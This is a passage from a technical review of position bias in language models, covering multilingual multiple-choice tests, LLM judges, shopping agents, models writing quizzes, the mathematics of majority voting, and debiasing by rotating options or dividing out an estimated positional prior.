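Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. In the English results, the evidence for this comes mainly from the smallest model. The averages for the other seven range from 3.8 to 8.2, with no clear trend by size. Qwen3-32B has the lowest average, and when Qwen3-235B had to answer directly, its spread was nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B.

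Written reasoning had a clearer effect. Telling the models to think step by step reduced the spread of every Qwen model, including a drop from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B. It did not help the two models with the least bias in direct answers. GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4. Examples can still affect a strong model, as GPT-5.2 had its largest English spread, 8.1 points, when the prompt contained five examples with reasoning.

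The researchers tested four other languages with 1,425 questions per language and the step-by-step prompt. The last column of the next table comes from their test with 20 documents.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish | 20 documents, average of four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
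| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

With 1,425 questions, a model that has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the order, would typically show a spread of about two points. Most of the spreads outside English are well above that, and they vary widely between languages. GPT-5.2 has a spread of 20.8 points in Chinese but only 6.0 in Japanese, and Qwen3-32B goes from 2.6 in Chinese to 29.5 in Arabic. Li and colleagues do not explain this variation, which anyone testing a model only in English could easily miss.

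The researchers tried reasoning mode only on the two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across positions. DeepSeek-V4 was already nearly even, and its accuracy fell slightly in reasoning mode, which they attributed to overthinking simple questions. Their conclusion that reasoning models are "nearly immune" to position bias therefore rests on two models from one developer. They did not test whether reasoning mode would remove GPT-5.2's 20.8-point position bias in Chinese.

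In the document test, most models did best when the document with the answer came first or last, the U-shape described earlier, but the effect was small. GPT-5.2 had a spread of 2.1 points in English, whereas older work cited by Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 dropped more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. Some of the remaining spread is probably chance, because each language had only 500 questions. If a model were certain about 400 of them and had even odds of getting each of the other 100 right, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 2.3 points across five positions.

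The task was also fairly easy in one respect, because the 19 other documents came at random from the same dataset and few of them would have been about the subject of the question. A search engine returns documents that all resemble the query, so the right one stands out less. The researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in reasoning mode to find out why. In 38% of the cases the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had missed the most relevant document.

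Li and colleagues suspected that examples with unevenly placed correct answers can create a position bias. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, March 2026) tested this on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question followed three worked examples whose correct answer was always B. When the correct answer to the question itself was not B, the models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned position.

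Afolabi and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is fair for a pull towards B. Gemini's results, if anything, look like avoidance of B. Compared with a control whose examples had mixed answers, its accuracy fell by 7 points when the correct answer was B and rose by 10 when it was not. An open hint influenced the models far more than the hidden pattern did. When the prompt named a wrong option as correct, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases.

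### Judges

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues examined the newest models in any of these tests: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge compared 439 pairs of responses in both orders and wrote a short explanation with its verdict. To separate the effect of order from chance, they also sent every pair a second time in the same order, and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after a swap. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for each 2026 judge. It was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024.

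This is good evidence of progress, since the pairs were hard enough that the 2026 judges agreed with the dataset about which response was better only 72% to 80% of the time. Some of these judges may still have a small bias, because Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if they can show that the bias exceeds 5 verdicts in 100.

The typed decision models did worse. Their position bias ranged from about 8 verdicts in 100 for Jev to 24 for Tev1. Clef, another typed decision model, is a retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B. Its bias was larger than Jev's, although Qwen3.8-27B itself stayed at 6 or below. The retraining, the lack of a written explanation, or the form of the request may have brought the bias back, but the experiment does not show which. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, but this did not prevent the bias.

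Slightly older judges give a more mixed picture. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 of them in March and April 2026 and published the audit in June. They showed each pair from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings, in both orders, and reported how far the first response's share of wins was from one half. To compare this with a flip rate, suppose that every verdict names a winner and that a judge picks the first response in both orders on a share *f* of the pairs. On all other pairs it sticks to one response, which comes first exactly once. The first place then wins

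$$P = f + \frac{1-f}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 2\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The same calculation works for a judge that favours the second position. Flips in opposite directions cancel in *P*, so the last column below is a minimum.

| Judge | Distance of *P* from one half | Pairs with a changed verdict, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 25% |
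| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | less than 1% |

Neither age nor price predicts the order of this list very well. GPT-5.4 had about six times the bias of the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini, and the two Gemini 2.5 models are at opposite ends of the list. Norman and colleagues had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. They had switched off these models' built-in reasoning to make the judges comparable, so the figures for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 may be higher than a user would find with reasoning on.

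The low value of Claude Haiku 4.5 does not carry over to other material. Also in October 2026, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three judges compare summaries of the same articles in both orders, with ties allowed. They then fitted a model in which each judge *j* has a constant position bias β<sub>*j*</sub>, and θ is the quality advantage of response A over response B. When A comes first, the odds of a verdict for A over one for B are

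$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{2\theta + 2\beta_j}$$

and when B comes first, the sign of β<sub>*j*</sub> changes. Zhang and colleagues estimated β at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For two equally good summaries, this means odds in favour of the second place of about 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1.

In the raw counts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave mismatched verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped. It picked whichever summary came second both times on 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 mismatches on the same material, and these favoured the second position only mildly. Testing Claude Haiku 4.5 on chatbot answers would not have revealed its bias in ranking summaries.

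### Shopping agents

Allouah and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in their mock shop, ACES, and published the results in August 2025 (revised that October). For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 pages, shuffling the products and randomly varying prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges such as "Sponsored". They fitted a choice model that scores each product on its attributes and its place on the page. In the table, their estimates are applied to eight identical products. An unbiased buyer would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

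| Model | Most favoured place | Least favoured place | Price rise that cancels a move to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | top row, second column: 27% | bottom row, first column: 3% | about 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | top row, first column: 37% | bottom row, third column: 4% | about 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | top row, third column: 20% | bottom row, second column: 6% | 17% |

All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ, so a seller could not aim for one position that is best for all of them. By the same estimates, the top row was worth as much as an extra quarter of a star in a product's rating for Claude Sonnet 4, and an eighth of a star for GPT-4.1.

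Given a plain ranked list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference in either format. The preferred position can also change without notice between versions of a model. An earlier preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row.

The price audit that Buecheler and colleagues published in October 2026 reports a lower figure, with GPT-4o choosing the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. But in most of these trials the model had other reasons to prefer one product, because one carried a selling point, such as a claim to be the best-seller, and cost up to 26% more than the other. In conditions where the selling point had little effect, GPT-4o chose the first product about 65% of the time. When the two products were identical and had the same price, every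 model in the audit almost always chose the first.

A small price difference could cancel this seemingly overwhelming preference in the models that paid attention to price. In these models, being listed first offset a price difference of at most 3.2%, or about $4 on a $130 pair of headphones. In GPT-4o mini it offset 14%. Two small models, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B (the model that chose the first option in about 97% of trials), still favoured the first product when it cost 80% more.

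This seems to conflict with ACES, where the top row offset a doubling of the price for two of the three models. The models and pages differ, but the difference in products may matter most. Buecheler and colleagues used pairs that matched in everything except price, so even a small saving was a clear reason to choose the cheaper one. The products in ACES had different brands, ratings and reviews, so price was only one consideration among several. The price difference that a position can offset thus depends on how much weight the model gives to price in that choice. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the 56.3% should not be taken as representative of shopping agents in late 2026.

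### Models that write quizzes

When a model writes a multiple-choice question, it can normally put the correct answer in any slot. The content doesn't favour any of them, so a fixed preference should show at full strength, even in a strong model. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, published in May 2026, reports a strong preference even in a strong model. Ten models each wrote about 1,000 questions in five school subjects. Spreading Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers evenly over the four slots would require moving 33% of them, compared with about 12% for the much smaller Mistral-7B. For Qwen3-30B, the figure was about 45% on questions about news articles.

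The direction of the bias depends on the model family. Llama-3.1-8B put the correct answer at A in 47.9% of the school questions it wrote, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 13.4%. The study also found that the model's internal state at the end of the question, before it has written any options, contains information about where the correct answer will go.

Simply asking the models to spread the correct answers evenly helped. It nearly removed the imbalance in DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro on some of the tasks, though smaller models still struggled. This suggests that larger models do have position preferences in this task but can follow an instruction that overrides them. They may also do well on exams because they know more of the answers, while still having some position preference. This inference is tentative because writing a list and choosing from one are different tasks.

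### How far the closeness of the options explains the results

The quiz and shopping results fit the account well, and the audit by Norman and colleagues provides a further test. They measured flip rates on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, which has 350 harder comparisons in mathematics, coding and other areas, each with one objectively correct answer. The median flip rate of 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Both models picked the correct answer on only about two thirds of the JudgeBench pairs.

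The flip rates of two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead fell by about 40%. These judges were right on about 96% of the JudgeBench pairs, so the "harder" set was the clearer one for them. Their results therefore support the account, provided that "close" means hard for that particular judge to tell apart.

The typed decision models allow a more direct check of whether irrelevant cues mostly change close decisions, because they output a confidence score with each verdict. Across most of the bias tests by Lukassen and colleagues, 30% of verdicts with a confidence below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. These figures pool several kinds of irrelevant cue, so they do not isolate the effect of order.

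Closeness cannot be the whole explanation, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the same summaries, but one had a very strong preference for the second position and the other had almost none. Claude Haiku 4.5 could also have declared a tie whenever it saw no difference. Clef and Qwen3.8-27B judged the same pairs and have the same origin, but differ in bias. In the mock shop, an update reversed which row Gemini favoured, although the products stayed the same. In all these cases, the size or direction of the bonus must have differed.

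Closeness explains other results poorly. It could account for GPT-5.2's 20.8-point position effect in Chinese only if the model were far less certain in Chinese than in Arabic or Japanese, and Li and colleagues report no evidence of that. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no bias on MT-Bench but showed one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML*, even though it was mostly not guessing there.

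So the account helps predict when a preference will show, but is much less useful for predicting its size or direction. Measuring those requires a test that changes the order of the options, using the same model, language and task as the planned application. Repeating the test in the same order can miss the bias. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge in the audit by Norman and colleagues, also had the highest reliability on repetition, at 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time.

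## What a majority vote computes when the order stays the same

As a model answers the same prompt more times, the share of samples with each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. With enough samples, the vote therefore returns the model's most probable answer to that exact prompt, whether or not that answer is right. If the model reasons before it answers, an answer's probability is the total probability of all the chains of reasoning that end in it.

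*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) contains an early proof of this convergence, and *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) adds what happens when the most probable answer is wrong. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability of the right answer, *p<sub>k</sub>* that of wrong answer *k*, and *N* the number of samples. If the right answer is the most probable one, then

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) \ge 1 - \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

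and if some wrong answer *k* is more probable than the right one, then

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) \le e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

As *N* grows, the first bound approaches one and the second approaches zero. The vote settles faster when the most probable answer has a larger lead over the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a similar bound that depends on the square of this lead, so halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee.

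### Two possible answers

The arithmetic is simplest when there are only two answers. If each sample is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the number of votes *m* is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_m(q) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k} q^k (1-q)^{m-k}$$

A majority vote over nine samples is right about 73% of the time when each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 27% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Adding a vote that makes the total even does not improve accuracy. Liu (2026) points out in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that ten votes with ties broken by a coin flip are exactly as accurate as nine.

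The formula applies to each question separately, so you can't tell from a model's average accuracy how much voting will help. Suppose a model scores 70% on a yes-or-no test. If it has a 70% chance of getting each question right, three votes raise its score to 78.4%. If it always gets the same 70% of the questions right and the rest wrong, voting changes nothing. Voting can also lower the score. A model that is always right on 60% of the questions and has a 25% chance of being right on each of the others also averages 70%, but its score falls toward 60% as votes are added.

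Liu shows that sampling two answers per question, on a test set with known answers, can be enough to rule out cases where voting lowers average accuracy. If pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none, a majority vote of three must be more accurate on average than a single answer. These proportions are estimated from a limited test set, so the comparison needs a margin for sampling error.

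### Why 40% can be enough

Now suppose there are four possible answers, and the model gives the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. With ties broken at random, nine votes pick the right answer about 60% of the time, and 25 votes about 80%. Voting helps even though most samples are wrong, because the errors are split among three answers.

Many of voting's successes come on problems that the model usually gets wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 samples from a small Llama model on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, and the vote was right on 45% of the problems. More than half of the samples were right on only 20% of the problems, so the other problems accounted for over half of the vote's successes. At least one sample was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote selects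 only the most common answer. Its accuracy hardly changed after about 64 samples.

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) reports counts for each problem from 160 answers by Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest. Overall, 64% of the answers were right, and the most common answer was right on 25 problems. On five of these 25, only 30% to 48% of the answers were right. On another problem, 28% were right, but the most common answer was 60671, even though every answer in this contest is below 1,000. On yet another problem, none of the 160 answers was right.

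Voting added between 4 and 23 points on AIME 2025 across the 11 models tested. For the six models also tested on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, it added between 1 and 8 points. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that wrong answers can spread across only three options on GPQA, compared with a thousand possible numbers on AIME.

Voting has fewer errors to correct when the model is strong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took five samples from GPT-5 on each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Voting raised accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 answers without making any right answer wrong. The first samples contained only about 28 errors, so the vote removed nearly two thirds of them, though the study calls the gain negligible. On a separate test of 77 questions, GPT-5's five samples agreed on every question. Two of the agreed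 answers were wrong, and taking more samples in the same way would not have corrected them.

### A biased order turns the vote around

Position bias matters here because it can change which answer is most probable. Suppose a question has four options and, as above, content alone would give the right option a probability of 0.40 and each wrong option 0.20. Suppose also that being listed first adds 0.30 to an option's probability, while being listed anywhere else subtracts 0.10. These adjustments cancel out, so the probabilities still add up to one.

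When the right option is last, its probability is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The wrong option in first place gets 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, and the other two get 0.10 each. The table compares how often a vote picks the right option in this case and in the cases without position bias.

| Votes | Right answer 60%, one rival | Right answer 40%, one rival | Right answer 40%, three rivals at 20% | Biased order: right answer 30%, first option 50% |
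|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 60% | 24% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 80% | 13% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 99% | 1% |

The last two columns describe the same model with the same knowledge. Taking 101 votes almost always gives the right answer without the position effect and almost never with it. The level of agreement is little warning of the error, since the winning option's share settles at half of the votes. If the right option were listed first, it would have a probability of 0.70 and nine votes would select it 98% of the time, so changing the order between votes is the obvious remedy.

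This can happen without the samples influencing one another. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions with the same Llama model and found that its success rate on a given problem varied little more than it would by chance. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined cases in which GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a wrong answer. On GPQA, independent draws from a fixed set of preferences reproduced over 80% of the measured agreement, though more of it remained unexplained on AIME. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used shuffling to show that some of these preferences depend on the order of the options.

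### Voting over long prompts

The most extensive test of voting under position bias is in Byerly and Khashabi's *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (2026). They tested eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, three Llama 3 models and three Qwen2.5 models. Across seven datasets, the models had to summarize reports, meetings and stories, or answer questions about long texts. The average text length ranged from about 3,600 to 18,400 words, depending on the dataset.

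For each of the 56 pairs of model and dataset, the study compared one greedily decoded answer with an answer chosen from eight samples at temperature 1. Only QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories, allowed an ordinary majority vote. For the other six datasets, GPT-4o read the eight responses and picked the one most consistent with the majority, a method called universal self-consistency that extends voting to free text.

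The results were poor. The table counts statistically significant changes, with two different scores for the same 24 summary pairs.

| Task and score | Pairs | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap with a reference summary | 24 | 0 | 19 |
| Summaries, graded by GPT-4o | 24 | 0 | 5 |
| Questions, accuracy or word overlap | 32 | 3 | 8 |

GPT-4o improved from 48.2 to 51.5 on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific articles. On MuSiQue, where answers require combining facts from several paragraphs, GPT-4o-mini improved from 33.3 to 36.1 and Llama-3.1-8B from 20.9 to 25.5. In 56 tests, chance alone would produce one or two such gains. Most losses on summaries were only a point or two, but some on questions were large. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 47.1 to 32.0 on Qasper, which Byerly and Khashabi attribute to poor instruction following, and Qwen2.5-3B fell from 42.1 to 31.3.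 Larger models generally lost less.

### Moving the key document

Byerly and Khashabi tested the effect of position using 2,655 real search queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 documents. Only one document contained the answer, and they put it at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The model had to answer the query in one task and identify the document containing the answer in the other.

When the models answered the query, accuracy followed the familiar U-shape. With 30 documents, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 15 points lower when the key document was in the middle. When the models had to identify the key document, accuracy fell steadily as that document moved later in the prompt, by about 40 points in the final third of a 30-document prompt. Repeating the question before and after the documents raised accuracy by two or three points for early positions in the answering task, but the position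 effect remained.

They also counted how many of the eight samples were right before any selection. In the answering task, it was rarer for most or all of the samples to be right when the key document was in the middle. In the identification task, with 30 documents and the right one at the end, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have succeeded. This is strong evidence that repeating a prompt does not remove position bias.

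One of their illustrations is less convincing. For the query "who wrote the first declaration of human rights", the expected answer is Cyrus, who appears in the last of 20 documents. Seven of the eight sampled answers were John Peters Humphrey, who drafted the Universal Declaration of 1948 and appears in the first document. Byerly and Khashabi treat this as a preference for the beginning. But one sample cites the sixth and eighth documents, another describes Humphrey as appearing in several, and most people would probably take the question to be about the Universal Declaration. The model might have given the same answer with the documents in any order.

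### How much of the loss is due to position bias

Byerly and Khashabi go further and conclude that voting amplifies position bias, and that this explains the losses on the seven datasets. But those datasets contain no comparison between positions, so the losses could have other causes.

Sampling itself can lower accuracy. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with the average score of single samples at temperature 1. On multiple-choice questions the two differed by at most about three points in either direction. But on grade-school mathematics, Qwen2-7B scored 83.5% with greedy decoding and 72.0% with sampling, and on programming tasks Llama-3-8B fell from 58.5% to 31.8%. These prompts are short and don't contain a long list of documents, so the drops cannot come from the model overlooking a document in the middle. A method that selects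 from random samples therefore often starts below the greedy baseline and has to make up the difference.

A majority vote can recover the right answer even when most samples are wrong, provided the wrong answers scatter. On one mathematics question, Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding gave the right answer, 4, while 89% of 128 samples were wrong. The four wrong samples they print lead to 10, 1, 16 and 9, so a vote might still have recovered the 4. In Wang and colleagues' original experiments, voting over chains of reasoning beat greedy decoding by a wide margin. Byerly and Khashabi told the models not to explain their answers on three of the datasets, including Qasper and QuALITY, and voting has much less to gain when answers are short and direct.

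When a model answers directly with one letter, voting can hardly improve on greedy decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable letter, and a vote converges on that same letter, so eight samples only give a noisy estimate of it. The results on QuALITY, the one dataset with a real vote, mostly fit this. Seven of the eight models lost between 0 and 1 point, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.

Whether voting appears to amplify position bias also depends on the baseline. In the worked example, the accuracy gap between having the right option first and having it last is 40 points for a single sample, 74 for nine votes and 100 for greedy decoding. Voting therefore increases the bias relative to one sample but reduces it relative to greedy decoding, the baseline in these experiments.

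The measurements support the same conclusion. In the identification task, selection from eight samples reduced accuracy most, by 20 to 25 points, when the key document was early in a long prompt, where the models did best. In the answering task, selection also did less harm when the document came later. If selection had widened the gap between positions, the largest losses should have come where the models were already weak. Part of the pattern may be a floor effect, since a model with 10% accuracy cannot lose 20 points. Still, losses of this size in the favoured position suggest that something other than position bias was involved.

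GPT-4o's selection is another possible cause, because a model can have a position bias when it chooses from a list, here of eight responses. Komiyama and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among five answers to AIME problems. A plain vote was right 85.4% of the time, while a model judge and the other practical methods reached at most 82.9%. The difference is within the margin of error, and their judge looked for the most correct answer rather than a consensus.

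Selecting answers by consensus sometimes helps on long texts. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), which introduced the method, reported better summaries of long documents. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve in Long-context Reasoning* (2024) sampled several answers about long texts, favoured those most consistent with the others, and used them to train the model further, which also improved its performance. Training on selected answers differs from voting on a new question, but the gains suggest that agreement among samples can be informative even when the prompt is long.

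The best evidence for amplification comes from varying the number of samples. In the identification task, accuracy fell as Byerly and Khashabi increased the number of samples from 4 to 16, as expected when the most probable answer is wrong. Lower quality in individual samples would not explain why accuracy kept falling as more were added. But a longer list may also have been harder for GPT-4o to select from. In the answering task, increasing the number from 8 to 16 improved accuracy by less than a point.

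A cleaner test would compare the vote with the average single sample at the same temperature, and use a program to count the votes wherever answers have a fixed form, such as a document number. Byerly and Khashabi did plot the accuracy of individual samples for Qwen2.5-7B, and it varied with position in the same way as the accuracy of the selected answers, so the bias was present before GPT-4o selected an answer. It is still unclear how much selection adds to the bias. The amount may be smaller with newer models, since moving the key document hardly affected GPT-5.2 in the English test by Li and colleagues.

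## Voting over different orders of the options

If the options change places between votes, a preference for the first position helps a different option each time and may cancel out.

The most thorough scheme asks the question in all *n*! orders of the *n* options. Rotation needs only *n* calls. For the options A, B, C and D, the rotations are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. A third scheme shuffles the options at random before each of *k* calls, with *k* set by the user's budget.

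| Number of options | All orders | Rotations | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | *k* |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | *k* |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | *k* |
| 8 | 40,320 | 8 | *k* |
| 20 | about 2.4 quintillion | 20 | *k* |

Random orders work for lists of any length but balance the positions only approximately. With four random orders of four options, a given option has a 32% chance of never coming first. In every scheme, the software must convert each letter back to the option it stood for before combining the answers. If mercury is option B in one order and option D in another, then "B" in the first and "D" in the second are votes for the same answer.

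### Why rotation cancels an additive effect

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested how well models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives. They asked each multiple-choice question in all its rotations, and proved that averaging the results removes position bias if the bias is additive. Suppose that content alone would give option *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and that standing at position ℓ changes this by δ<sub>ℓ</sub>, whichever option stands there. In any single order the probabilities must add up to one. The *p<sub>i</sub>* already do, so the δ<sub>ℓ</sub> must add up to zero. Over the *n* rotations, option *i* visits each position exactly once, and its average probability is

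$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} (p_i + \delta_\ell) = p_i + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \delta_\ell = p_i$$

This also removes label bias, because "A" stays in first place while the contents move, so δ<sub>1</sub> includes both effects. The same calls can be used to measure the bias, since δ<sub>ℓ</sub> equals the average probability of position ℓ over all rotations, minus 1/*n*.

In the numerical example of the previous section, content gives the right option a probability of 0.40 and each wrong one 0.20, while first place adds 0.30 and every other place subtracts 0.10. With the question about the liquid metal, the four rotations look like this:

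| Order | Mercury | Iron | Tin | Zinc | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, iron, tin, zinc | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | mercury |
| Iron, tin, zinc, mercury | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | iron |
| Tin, zinc, mercury, iron | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | tin |
| Zinc, mercury, iron, tin | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | zinc |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | mercury |

Four calls recover exactly the probabilities that the model would have given without position bias.

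### Averaging, sampling and counting

Counting votes fails to identify the right answer in this example, as the last column of the table shows. If the most probable answer in each rotation counts as one vote, as happens with greedy decoding, every option gets one vote and the result is a four-way tie. Using all 24 orders doesn't help, since each option then gets six votes. Counting discards the useful information that mercury still has a probability of 0.30 when it is not first, while a wrong option that is not first has only 0.10.

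Counting top answers works when the bias is weaker. In this example, the correct option, mercury, leads by 0.20 on content, and first place adds 0.40 more than any other place. If first place added less than 0.20 more, mercury would win in all four rotations.

Sampling avoids the tie without access to the probabilities. Suppose the software reshuffles the options before every call and draws one answer at temperature 1. Averaged over the random orders, each draw has a 40% chance of being mercury and a 20% chance of being each of the other options. These are the same chances as for a model without position bias, so mercury wins a vote of 101 draws about 99% of the time, compared with 1% when it is always listed last.

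Averaging needs far fewer calls than voting, since four calls give the exact result. But it requires the probabilities of the answer letters, which some providers do not reveal. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* estimated these probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo from the frequencies of 100 sampled answers. If the model reasons before it answers, the letter probabilities reflect only the chain of thought it happened to write, so the user has to sample several chains anyway.

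### When the effect is not additive

The additive assumption cannot hold in general, if only because an option with a probability of 0.05 cannot lose 0.10. In the rough score used earlier to define position bias, a position adds a bonus, which the exponential in the sampling formula turns into a factor that multiplies the option's weight.

Suppose first place multiplies an option's weight by four. Mercury has a probability of 73% when it comes first and 25% everywhere else. The average over four rotations is 37% for mercury and 21% for each wrong option, so the right answer still wins, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 16. With a factor of 20 the lead is only 6 points, and as the factor grows further, all four averages approach 25%. Under a bias of this kind, averaging over all orders always ranks the options correctly, but averaging over rotations alone may not when two options are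 nearly tied.

This case can also be corrected exactly by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over the rotations, exponentiating the averages, and rescaling the results to add up to one. This gives back 40% and 20% because the logarithm turns a product into a sum.

Neither kind of average deals fully with effects that depend on which options are neighbours. Rotation hardly changes the neighbours, since B directly follows A in three of the four rotations of ABCD. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, found evidence of such an effect in Claude 3 Haiku. They identified the wrong option most similar in meaning to the right one and varied the distance between the two. The model's rate of choosing this wrong option was 43.6% when the two were adjacent and 33.4% when they were apart. Accuracy was about 67% in both cases, so these rates are presumably shares of the wrong answers only.

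Averaging over all orders at least puts each option next to every possible set of neighbours equally often. The result also cannot depend on the order in which the options were originally listed. An average over rotations alone can depend on that order, because the 24 orders of four options fall into six sets of four rotations, and each set can produce a different average.

### Estimating the bias once and dividing it out

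Rotation multiplies the cost of every question by the number of options. If a model's preferences are similar from one question to the next, it should be enough to measure them on a few questions and correct the rest. This is the idea of PriDe, a method introduced in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. It assumes the multiplicative form, with a prior for each position and its label:

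$$P_{\text{observed}}(\ell) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\ell) \times P_{\text{content}}(o_\ell)$$

where *o*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the option at position ℓ. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each of them in all rotations.
2. For each position, average the logarithms of its probabilities over the rotations. Every option has stood there once, so the content contributes the same amount to every position, and rescaling leaves only the prior.
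3. Average the priors of these questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide the probability of each position by its prior, and rescale.

In the example where first place has four times the weight, the prior is 4/7 for the first position and 1/7 for each of the others. With mercury last, the model assigns 50% to the first option, 12.5% to the second and third, and 25% to mercury. Dividing by the prior and rescaling to 100% gives 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%. If 5% of the questions are used to estimate the prior, a four-option test needs an average of 1.15 calls per question instead of four, and the estimate doesn't require the right answers.

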